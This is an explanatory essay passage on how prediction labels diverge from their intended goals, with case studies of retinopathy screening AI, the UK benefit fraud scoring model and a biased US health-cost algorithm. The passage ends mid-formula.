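The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The label was "more than mild" disease, defined as level 35 or higher on an established severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina. Under American ophthalmologists' guidelines, people below this threshold return in a year and the rest see a specialist. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded 852 of the patients from scans of retinal thickness and wide-angle stereo photographs taken by certified photographers. The system was given only ordinary photographs, taken by clinic staff with four hours of training. It flagged 87.2% of the people with the disease (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its *specificity*). US regulators then authorized it, making it the first diagnostic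 AI in any field of medicine that they allowed to work without a clinician checking the result.

This label is well grounded for three reasons. First, the severity scale is linked to the loss of sight that patients fear. In a later trial, reported in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) put the risk of at least moderate vision loss after a positive result at about 11% within a year and 35% within three years if the patient goes untreated. After a negative result, the risk is below 1.8%. Second, the graders had better information than the system, so they could catch disease it could not detect. Third, whether an eye is diseased when it is photographed does not depend on what the system then decides, so the label avoids most of the problems that past decisions cause in bail or child welfare records, and measurement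 error is the main concern left.

In the 2024 trial, the system's measured accuracy also depended on the reference standard. The trial used a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina. The system appeared to find 97.3% of diseased eyes when compared with experts' grades of the same photographs, but only 79.6% when compared with their grades of wider photographs and scans. It missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Experts who saw only the handheld photographs missed the same 14, mostly because the damage lay outside the picture. A builder who relied on their agreement with the system would have been falsely reassured about those eyes.

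The evidence is weaker on whether acting on the score advances the goal. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of such systems measure diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients. Randomized trials have found that the technology gets more people examined, but a referral can protect a patient's sight only if treatment follows.

### Clinical tools built on the data at hand

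In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten recent papers on clinical decision tools built on the text of electronic health records. For each paper, they worked out which label the clinical goal required and compared it with the label the developers used. The two did not match in three of the ten papers.

One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria. Its developers trained it on past decisions that had not always followed those criteria, because relabelling the records would have taken too long. Another was meant to detect depression in cancer patients earlier, since doctors often overlook it. But the training data labelled patients whose depression had been overlooked as not depressed, so the developers were teaching the model to repeat the oversight. A third was meant to direct people with lower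 back pain to the best treatment. Its developers had records of which treatment patients were sent to, but no follow-up data on whether it worked.

The developers of all three tools discussed the problem in their papers. They carried on because the data could still serve other aims, such as saving staff time or showing that an extra source of text improves accuracy. They were less careful in their summaries. The abstract of the back pain paper refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", although the developers had no data on which treatments were optimal.

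Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that ten papers are too few to show how common this is. The other seven may have faults that a reader could not detect. But the three cases do show that knowing about a mismatch does not always stop developers.

### The builder's responsibility

Jacobs and Wallach see the wrong as avoidable carelessness. The builder chose the label, could have tested the assumption behind it, and could have foreseen at least some of the harm. Patients and defendants usually had no say in the choice and may not know anyone made it. Researchers are often no more careful than builders. Of the 72 experiments Guerdan and colleagues reviewed on how people make decisions with an algorithm's help, 66 treated the label as identical to the goal.

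The charge fits the Universal Credit case, where a simple check might have exposed the fault, better than it fits some others. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care and found that they did think about validity, though seldom in those terms. They printed essays and asked former teachers to explain the grades, or went through veterinary notes with a vet twenty or thirty times to settle which animals had a disease. They also had reasons to accept imperfect labels. One declined to ask schools for more tests because testing takes time from teaching.

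Still, the data scientists were strict about accuracy but flexible about validity. One would not proceed with a model whose AUC was below 0.7, but nobody described a comparable cut-off for validity, which no single number measures. Another first tried to predict heart complications in diabetics, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. That choice was tolerable in a project meant to demonstrate a method, as the data scientist said, but in a clinic, doctors would have heard about one illness rather than another because it was easier to predict.

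One of the 15 gave up a project whose model predicted the results of coeliac disease tests quite accurately, because doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team looked for a way around this and found none. Builders often cannot obtain a better label. This view then requires them to stop, or at least to claim no more than the label supports, so "repair" is too narrow a word for what it demands. The back pain developers may have been right to publish, but they had no grounds for using the word "optimal".

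### Goals that nobody agrees on

Specialists accept a severity scale for retinopathy, but there is no such scale for "quality" or "importance". An error is the distance between a measurement and a true value, so if people disagree about the true value, it is hard to see what a builder could repair. Jacobs and Wallach accept that people disagree about quality. They call it an *essentially contested* construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that may conflict, and they criticize research on fair selection for assuming that a person's features can be accurately mapped to their "true quality".

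They reply that a builder must state which understanding the score is meant to capture. People can then separate the question of whether the score measures that understanding well, which evidence can help to settle, from the question of whether it is the right understanding, which depends on values. Their main example is the argument over whether COMPAS is fair. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker answered that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

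Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't, in each of two groups of 100. In one group 50 people reoffend, so the score flags 40 of them and 10 others, and a flag is right 80% of the time. In the other group 20 reoffend, so it flags 16 of them and 16 others, and a flag is right half the time. The error rates are equal, but the flags are not equally reliable. Mathematicians have proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Better measurement of reoffending would not decide which standard a court should prefer. Jacobs and Wallach object that putting the dispute in mathematical terms hides that choice from the people it affects.

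This reply would improve the editor's system. If the editor had to write down that "important" meant "likely to change what doctors do", everyone could see that citations were a poor label, and pure mathematicians could object that the definition left them out. But the journal would still need a single ranking of 5,000 manuscripts. Someone would have to choose one definition or decide how to weigh several, and the seven questions give little help with that. Testing convergent validity, for example, requires an established measure for comparison, and when the goal is contested, each side will reject the other's measure. Jacobs and Wallach do say that nobody should use the scores where doing so would compromise values that people want to uphold, but they leave open who has the authority to decide that.

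## The view that some judgements about people should not rest on predictions

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that institutions should not, by default, use predictive scores to make serious decisions about people. In its view, predictive optimization has faults that a better label or model cannot remove, so an institution should use it only after showing why its own system avoids them.

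### Eight systems in use

Wang and colleagues would count a college as using predictive optimization if it admitted the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. They would not count a college that trained a model to imitate its admissions officers, because that model copies past judgements and does not predict a future event.

They searched 387 news stories, research papers, reports and descriptions of data-science contests, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight that seriously affect people's lives. Wang and colleagues list what each developer wanted to know and what it used instead:

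| System | Goal | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Whether to release a defendant, and on what bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success in the job after hiring | Whether to interview or hire someone |
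| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies by college | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone was assessed as high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health costs | Whether to offer a patient extra care |
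| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death, or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure someone, and at what price |

Wang and colleagues then checked seven criticisms against each system. Of the 56 combinations, they found concrete evidence for 22 and partial or circumstantial evidence for 34, and they blame many of the gaps on companies' secrecy. They also picked especially consequential systems and worked out the criticisms while studying them, so the result is weaker evidence about other systems than it may look. Six of the criticisms are:

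- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student who seems likely to drop out may simply be moving to another city.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the model scores. Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending in its training data.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. A model with two features did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
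- Technical adjustments cannot remove every kind of unequal performance between groups whose outcomes differ.
- Proper explanations and appeals would use up much of the time that automation saves.
- People respond to scores. A proposed US score for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to look after theirs, because those whose kidneys failed younger were more likely to get a transplant.

### Why a better label may not help

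The remaining criticism is that the label and the goal don't match. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of this for COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and ImpactPro, and partial evidence for the other five. Sometimes nobody can observe the goal, as with crimes that never lead to an arrest. Sometimes nobody has defined it. For job performance, HireVue's models have used sales for salespeople, a year's retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. A single label may also miss parts of the goal, since a good salesperson closes deals but also helps colleagues and is polite to customers. And an institution's goal may differ from the public's, as when police want to issue more speeding tickets but the public wants safer roads.

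Jacobs and Wallach would accept nearly all of this, and would ask the builder to find a better label. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better label is enough. They acknowledge that social scientists also rely on imperfect proxies, but mostly to study groups. A predictive system uses a proxy to decide what happens to one person, who suffers all the harm if the proxy is wrong.

Repairs can also remove the reason institutions buy these systems, which is that they are quick to set up from existing records. To learn how its own decisions affect repayment, a lender would have to run an experiment and wait years for the results. A college could combine grades, leadership and need into a single label, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, think such combinations quickly become unwieldy and are rarely debated much.

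### Choosing a label means choosing between values

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare two ways to set an admissions policy. In the traditional way, a committee argues about which facts should count and how much weight each should have. With predictive optimization, the committee argues mainly about which outcome to predict, and the training data then determine the weights. If it chooses first-year grades, an applicant's financial need will count only as far as it predicts those grades. The committee has then decided that need doesn't matter in its own right, perhaps without ever discussing it.

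EAB Navigate predicts who will leave college, but colleges define leaving differently. Some use enrolment the following autumn as the label, while others use graduation within four years or at any time. A student who takes a term off for a family emergency may count as a dropout under the first definition but not the last. Collecting more data would not settle which definition a college should use, because that depends on what the college thinks it owes its students.

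An explicit label can also make a value judgement visible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a study by Johnson and Zhang of how US housing authorities allocate help with rent. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, and seldom explained why. Anyone building a model would have had to say which outcome the programme was for. This is an advantage over vague rules, provided that the people affected can see the label and dispute it.

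It also matters whether the label is a poor proxy or an accurate measure of a bad goal. When health costs are used to choose patients for extra care, people usually call them a bad proxy for medical need. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs. If so, costs were the right label for its purpose, and critics should object to the purpose.

Wang and colleagues point to the first months of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States as an example of an alternative. A predictive system designed to save lives would have ranked people by their risk of death. Officials instead put people into groups, such as older people, health workers and other essential workers. They relied partly on prediction to form the groups, since age strongly predicts the risk of death, but health workers also went early because they had put themselves in danger for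 others. People could understand and debate these rules. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many more lives a ranking by risk would have saved.

### Who has to justify the system

In the abstract of a 2022 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote that its problems cause it "to fail on its own terms". That phrase was already in the introduction to the 2023 draft, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new argument, but it narrows the main claim. Calling a system illegitimate means that an institution has no right to use it on people. A system fails on its own terms if it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, and a developer could rebut that charge with good evidence.

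Both versions put the burden of proof on developers, and the 2023 draft also puts it on the institutions that use their systems. Wang and colleagues argue that the faults come from the way people build these models, so a new system will probably share them. They also hold that anyone with power over other people should always have to justify it. At present, critics have to expose flawed systems one at a time, often long after release. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers measured an AUC of 0.63.

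Wang and colleagues list 27 questions for developers to answer before release. They concede that a system open to all seven criticisms can still be legitimate. For example, a travel agency can legitimately use a model to guess who wants a holiday and send them advertisements, because little depends on the result. A system with higher stakes might also be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause serious harm. Kleinberg and colleagues also compare a model with the available alternatives, but Wang and colleagues want the institution to make that comparison and defend it before it uses the model on anyone.

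### From "likely to leave" to "lacks diligence"

Much of the case against basing some judgements about people on predictions depends on systems performing worse than promised. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that an institution can wrong someone even when its forecast is accurate. Its main example is an employer whose model predicts how long new employees will stay.

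Suppose 60% of past employees who had held three jobs in the previous four years left within a year, and a well-calibrated model gives an applicant with that history a 60% risk of leaving. The hiring manager concludes that the applicant lacks diligence and rejects the application. The manager has taken three steps, and each needs its own support. Applying the 60% figure to this applicant requires a reason to think that the applicant resembles the past employees in the ways that matter. Concluding that the applicant lacks diligence requires evidence about diligence, which the model's data did not include. Rejecting the applicant requires a reason why this job needs someone who will stay.

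More employment records would not support the second step. Let O be everything the employer has recorded and Z the applicant's diligence, which nobody recorded. Mukundan and colleagues write the combined distribution as

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

where p(o) describes the records and q(z | o) is an assumption about how diligence relates to them. The employer can learn p(o) perfectly and still be free to choose almost any q. On one assumption, most people who left early were careless. On another, most were diligent people who left because of bad shifts or better pay elsewhere. Both assumptions fit the records equally well, so only a different kind of evidence could help the employer choose between them.

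Mukundan and colleagues object on grounds of dignity and autonomy, because the applicant's prospects come to depend on how other people behaved and the applicant has no effective way to reply. A right to correct inaccurate data does not help, since the job history is accurate and the dispute is about what it means. The applicant also cannot easily prove that they are diligent. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want the employer to provide evidence for its claim or stop making it.

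Mukundan and colleagues derive this duty from a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognized privacy as a fundamental right. The court required the state to show that any interference with privacy has a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Mukundan and colleagues propose extending this requirement to conclusions that institutions draw from data, and to private companies as well as the state. The court did not decide whether it extends that far. They also build on the "right to reasonable inferences" that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed in 2019. As Mukundan and colleagues describe that right, whether an inference is justified depends on its relevance, acceptability and reliability. The manager's conclusion fails on reliability, even though the forecast behind it passes. The European Union's AI Act already bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data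 in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The employer could drop the word "diligence" and say only that it prefers people who are likely to stay. Mukundan and colleagues accept that evidence about other people can support a forecast of who will stay. The employer would then have to explain why staying matters enough to reject someone, and could no longer present the rejection as a judgement of character.

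### Fraud and error in British benefit claims

New claimants of Universal Credit may wait up to six weeks for their first payment. Many ask for an advance, which they repay from later payments. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests, and staff review those it scores as riskiest before approving or declining them.

It is unclear whether the label is fraud. The department's accounts for 2021–22, quoted by The Independent, described a model built on "historic fraud and error data". UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the government's auditors described the training data as claimants' records and fraud referrals. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the label comes from the outcomes of past requests. Fraud, such as inventing a child, is different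 from an error, such as mistyping a date, and a referral shows only that somebody was suspicious.

The department has also described the score in two ways. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, report that it told one member of the public that the model does not flag claims for fraud investigation but only identifies those with a high risk of "incorrectness". The December 2025 record calls the output the probability that an advance is fraudulent. If honest mistakes count towards the label, that description misnames what the score measures, as the editor's "importance score" did, and also suggests dishonesty.

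DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) treats a flag as correct if staff then decline the request, and describes such requests as confirmed fraud. But staff might decline a request because of a mistake or a missing document. By this measure, the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. Staff also review a random sample and do not know which requests the model picked, so the score cannot sway them. Still, many of the flags could be false alarms. If staff declined 2% of the random sample, they would decline 6% of the flagged requests and approve the other 94%.

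Computer Weekly reported in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* that an earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the 2025 assessment, the department found that the model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although staff declined a smaller share of the flagged requests from those groups. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it. This check relies on staff decisions, so if staff were unfairly suspicious of some group, their refusals would make the model's flags look correct.

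The published evidence supports the claim that flagged requests are more likely than others to deserve a second look, but it does not support calling them "fraudulent". Staff see no risk score, and legitimate requests that the model flags take a median of one day longer. Before the model was introduced, every claimant had to attend an appointment in person to receive an advance.

The public has also had little chance to debate how many honest people should wait so that the department can catch a dishonest one. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* puts the number of people scored in one year at about a million. Currie and Spring examined 51 freedom of information requests about the department's automated checks and found that the department had fully answered seven. It released its 2024 fairness analysis to one person after refusing similar requests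 from others, and it still withheld details of the training data from its December 2025 record. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (April 2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, who said the case showed that departments must be open about machine learning if they want the public's trust.

### Officials and interviewers make unsupported inferences too

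The employer in the hiring example could reply that interviewers judge diligence from a firm manner or a tidy CV, with no more evidence than there is for the model's score. Mukundan and colleagues agree, and say that interviews and work samples also need validation. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective and that for many jobs there may be no good way to tell who will do well, but does not think this excuses the software. Its makers advertise audits for bias, yet as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video, a hiring tool gave the video a much higher score.

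Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object to comparing a model with one person deciding alone. Banks, colleges and large employers usually limit individual discretion by setting rules, requiring reasons and allowing appeals, because individuals are biased and inconsistent. A model that replaces the whole procedure may remove these protections along with the human error. The objection is strong for a court or a benefits office, but weaker for a small company whose manager hires on instinct and hears no appeals.

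Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery when neither the model nor the interview has good evidence behind it. Everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance, and nobody's character is judged. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that people would not tolerate an employer who chose by flipping a coin, because arbitrary decisions show a lack of respect. A lottery can be compatible with that view if the employer cannot tell the qualified applicants apart, since it then has a reason to draw lots. If the model has some predictive value, though, an employer that uses a lottery loses it. Wang and colleagues also doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail.

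### When average results improve

Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that drops its minimum driving age and licenses people with a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first, even though the state expects to license more teenagers. But families cannot plan for when a child will drive, applicants from rich neighbourhoods get better scores, and refused applicants cannot find out why. The improvement then shrinks, partly because the developers used speeding violations as a proxy for accidents. The example would be more useful if the improvement lasted, because the harder question is whether anything would be wrong in that case.

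On Mukundan and colleagues' argument, a measured fall in deaths would count in the system's favour, because that benefit doesn't depend on any claim about a teenager's character. But the state would still owe a refused applicant a justification for treating other people's driving as grounds for refusal, and a real chance to challenge it. Calling the applicant reckless would need further evidence. The state would also have put accident risk ahead of a teenager's need to get to work, and the public should have had a say in that.

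Narayanan raises a similar question about jailing people before trial. Even if COMPAS treated racial groups identically, people could still ask whether a state may lock someone up for a crime they have not committed. Narayanan doesn't take a side but thinks that debates about bias have drawn attention away from this question. The New York simulations don't resolve it either, although they suggest that refusing to use a model can do harm. Wang and colleagues mention that reminding defendants of their court dates, a gentler option, reduces the number who fail to appear.

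On this view, it is wrong to treat a person according to a claim that the evidence does not support, or to settle a disputed question of value without letting the people affected argue about it, however good the results are on average. The institution that relies on the score is accountable for both wrongs, even if it bought the model from someone else.

### Which uses the argument reaches

The argument is strongest when one powerful body makes a serious decision that people cannot avoid, as in pretrial detention or a child protection investigation. Wang and colleagues ask for more justification when a government decides than when a company does, and when the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. They ask for less when people can go elsewhere, but a private company that runs the only test universities accept can also have great power.

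Many predictions are outside this view's scope. Traffic forecasts do not judge anyone. Systems that detect diabetic retinopathy identify a disease that is already present, and Mukundan and colleagues use that task as an example of a well-supported inference. Wang and colleagues object less to a model that postpones hip and knee operations only for the riskiest 1% of patients than to one that decides who gets an operation at all. Software that grades essays by imitating teachers is not predictive optimization, because it predicts no future event. Mukundan and colleagues' argument could still apply to it if a school treats the grade as proof that a pupil can reason well.

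The journal editor's score is a borderline case. It ranks papers rather than people, and a journal has less power than a court. But careers depend on publication, and no author was asked before citations became the label that defined "important". The researchers who wrote the dosing paper could at least send it to another journal. They would have a much stronger complaint if every journal in their field used the same system.

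## Does accuracy on the proxy show accuracy on the goal?

A score may not rise with the goal even if it predicts a proxy well and the proxy rises with the goal. People who defend a proxy often combine these two facts to argue otherwise. The journal editor, for example, could argue that the score must rise with importance because it predicts citations well and citations rise with importance. The two facts support this conclusion much less than most people would guess, as a short calculation shows.

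### What two correlations can establish

A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (exactly in step). Suppose the score has a correlation of a with the proxy, and the proxy has a correlation of b with the goal. The score's correlation with the goal can then lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

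If a and b are both 0.7, which is strong by the standards of most research on people, then ab is 0.49 and the square root is 0.51, so the score's correlation with the goal could be anything from about −0.02 to 1.00. If a and b are both 0.9, the two terms are 0.81 and 0.19, so the correlation is between 0.62 and 1.00.

The first range is so wide because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Put all three quantities on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write

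score = a × proxy + e

goal = b × proxy + f

Here e and f are the parts of the score and the goal, respectively, that do not follow the proxy. The score's correlation with the goal equals ab plus the covariance of e and f. The values of a and b determine the variances of e and f, which are 1 − a² and 1 − b², but not whether e and f rise together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated.

Suppose health spending depends equally on how ill people are and on how easily they can get to a doctor, and that illness and access are unrelated. Spending then has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. A model that measured only access would predict spending quite well, but its scores would have no relation to illness.

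Let a be the score's correlation with the proxy and b the proxy's correlation with the goal, both positive. The score is certain to correlate positively with the goal only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Improving the model raises a, which narrows the range of possible correlations between score and goal towards b rather than 1. A model that predicts the proxy perfectly produces the same values as the proxy, so its correlation with the goal is exactly b.

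Few real scores are likely to be at the bottom of the range, because much of what predicts a proxy is usually also related to the goal. But a correlation is an average over everyone, so even when it is high, the proxy can understate the goal for one group. The best-known example comes from American hospitals.

### An algorithm that predicted health costs

Many US health systems run *care management programmes*, which give patients with complicated illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Outsiders can rarely examine these algorithms closely. But for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one algorithm's scores, input data and label, as well as records of what happened to the patients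 afterwards.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending for that year from the previous year's insurance claims. It used data on diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

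Black and white patients given the same score by the algorithm went on to have similar health costs, which were what it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked calibration separately for each group would have found little wrong.

The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

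Costs did not match health because patients do not always get the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors.

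Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses. The $1,801 shortfall in spending on Black patients appeared only when the researchers compared people who were equally ill. Better cost prediction would not have helped, since an accurate model must reproduce that gap.

To see how the gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated an algorithm without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients later turned out to have, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions. The 46.5% figure therefore shows the size of the disparity, but a hospital shouldn't expect a better model to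 raise the share that far.

### Three labels for the same patients

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their labels. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers then looked at the roughly 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

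| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model's top 3% of patients had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, over three times what a random choice would give. That figure gives some support to the view that a useful correlation is enough. But the model trained on conditions was better at finding illness and nearly doubled the share of Black patients in that top group. The choice of label changed who would get help much more than it changed any overall measure of performance, so a hospital comparing only those measures could easily have thought the choice unimportant.

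A hospital might still prefer the cost model if its main aim were to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money is one purpose of the programmes, and they call the choice of costs reasonable. But they point out that the programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A hospital that wants savings therefore has good reason to predict avoidable costs, which would also have given Black patients more places.

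The count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the count understates their need too, and the true gap is wider than the study found. The blood tests and blood pressure readings make it unlikely that the gap comes only from how doctors record diagnoses.

### How little the doctors corrected

The algorithm did not make the final choice for most patients. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports that Optum, which sells the algorithm, said it was no substitute for a doctor's expertise. Doctors who know their patients might notice that one is much sicker than the score indicates, and could then make up for the faulty label.

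Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because they knew who had joined the programme. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black. If it had ignored the score and chosen only by predicted conditions, the figure would have been 29.2%.

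The enrolled patients were also no sicker than randomly chosen patients with the same scores. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, against 3.4% for the random group. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised the share to 6.4%. This comparison may be partly unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and other administrative rules. Whatever the reason, the human step removed very little of the disparity.

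### What became of the algorithm

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with costs, without changing the rest of the algorithm. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

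The researchers had not named the product, but journalists identified it as Optum's Impact Pro. On 25 October 2019, two New York regulators wrote to the head of Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. They told the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading". Its reason, according to Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, was that health systems use many kinds of data besides costs to select patients. In a reply carried by Government Technology, the company described its cost model as "highly predictive of cost". This was correct, and the study had found the same thing, but it did not address the complaint, which was about illness.

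The evidence that a better label works is much stronger than the evidence that hospitals received one. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to put a better label into a future version of Impact Pro. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use more than four years later, but did not say whether Impact Pro was among them.

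### Predicting who goes to the doctor

Like spending, a diagnosis in a hospital record depends on who seeks care. People may be less suspicious of a diagnosis because spending is more obviously a stand-in for health. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, had already warned that health data measure both a model's inputs and its outcomes imperfectly.

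Their example was a model that predicted strokes from hospital records. Some of its strongest predictors made medical sense, such as a previous stroke or a history of heart disease. Others had no obvious link to stroke: an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. A person usually has to see a doctor for one of these to be recorded, and many people with a lump or sore sinuses never go.

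A recorded stroke requires the same willingness and ability to seek care. The patient has to notice the symptoms and get to a hospital, and a doctor has to order the right tests. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a mild stroke, both among those who see doctors readily and among those who avoid them. If doctors record nine of every ten strokes in the first group but only five of every ten in the second, the recorded rates are 0.9% and 0.5%. Anything that identifies people in the first group, such as a colonoscopy, will then predict a recorded stroke, even though both groups have the same risk of stroke.

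The odd predictors suggest what the model had learned but don't prove it. An injury, for instance, might come from a fall caused by an earlier, unnoticed stroke. A colonoscopy is harder to explain this way. Testing the model on held-out patients would not settle the question, because their records have the same gaps. If the model did learn who sees doctors, a hospital that used its scores to offer stroke prevention would favour people who already get plenty of care.

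In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) consider bias from mismeasured proxies harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. One reason, as in the stroke model, is that the odd predictors would raise the model's measured accuracy.

### When an extra predictor does harm

Developers commonly give a model every fact they have, expecting useful facts to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm. This is reasonable if the label is the goal, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding facts can do harm when the label is a proxy.

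An invented example with two patients shows how. Both cost $5,000 last year. One lives beside a clinic and uses it often, though last year was unusually quiet. The other lives far from any doctor and rarely goes, but had an expensive emergency last year. To compare need with spending, measure need in dollars, as what each patient's care would cost next year if both had the same access:

| | Patient near the clinic | Patient far away |
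|---|---|---|
| Spending last year | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Spending next year (the proxy) | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Need next year (the goal) | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Prediction from past spending alone | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Prediction from past spending and distance | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The model that uses only past spending is off by $1,000 in predicting each patient's future spending. Adding distance removes that error. But as estimates of each patient's need, the first model's predictions are off by $1,000 and the second's by $2,000, and the second model ranks the two patients in the wrong order. The distant patient had the same past spending despite poor access to care, which is a sign of greater illness, but the second model uses distance only to predict lower spending.

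In the published version of the paper, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give an exact formula for the change. In simplified notation, adding a predictor changes the average squared error on the goal by

G − 2C

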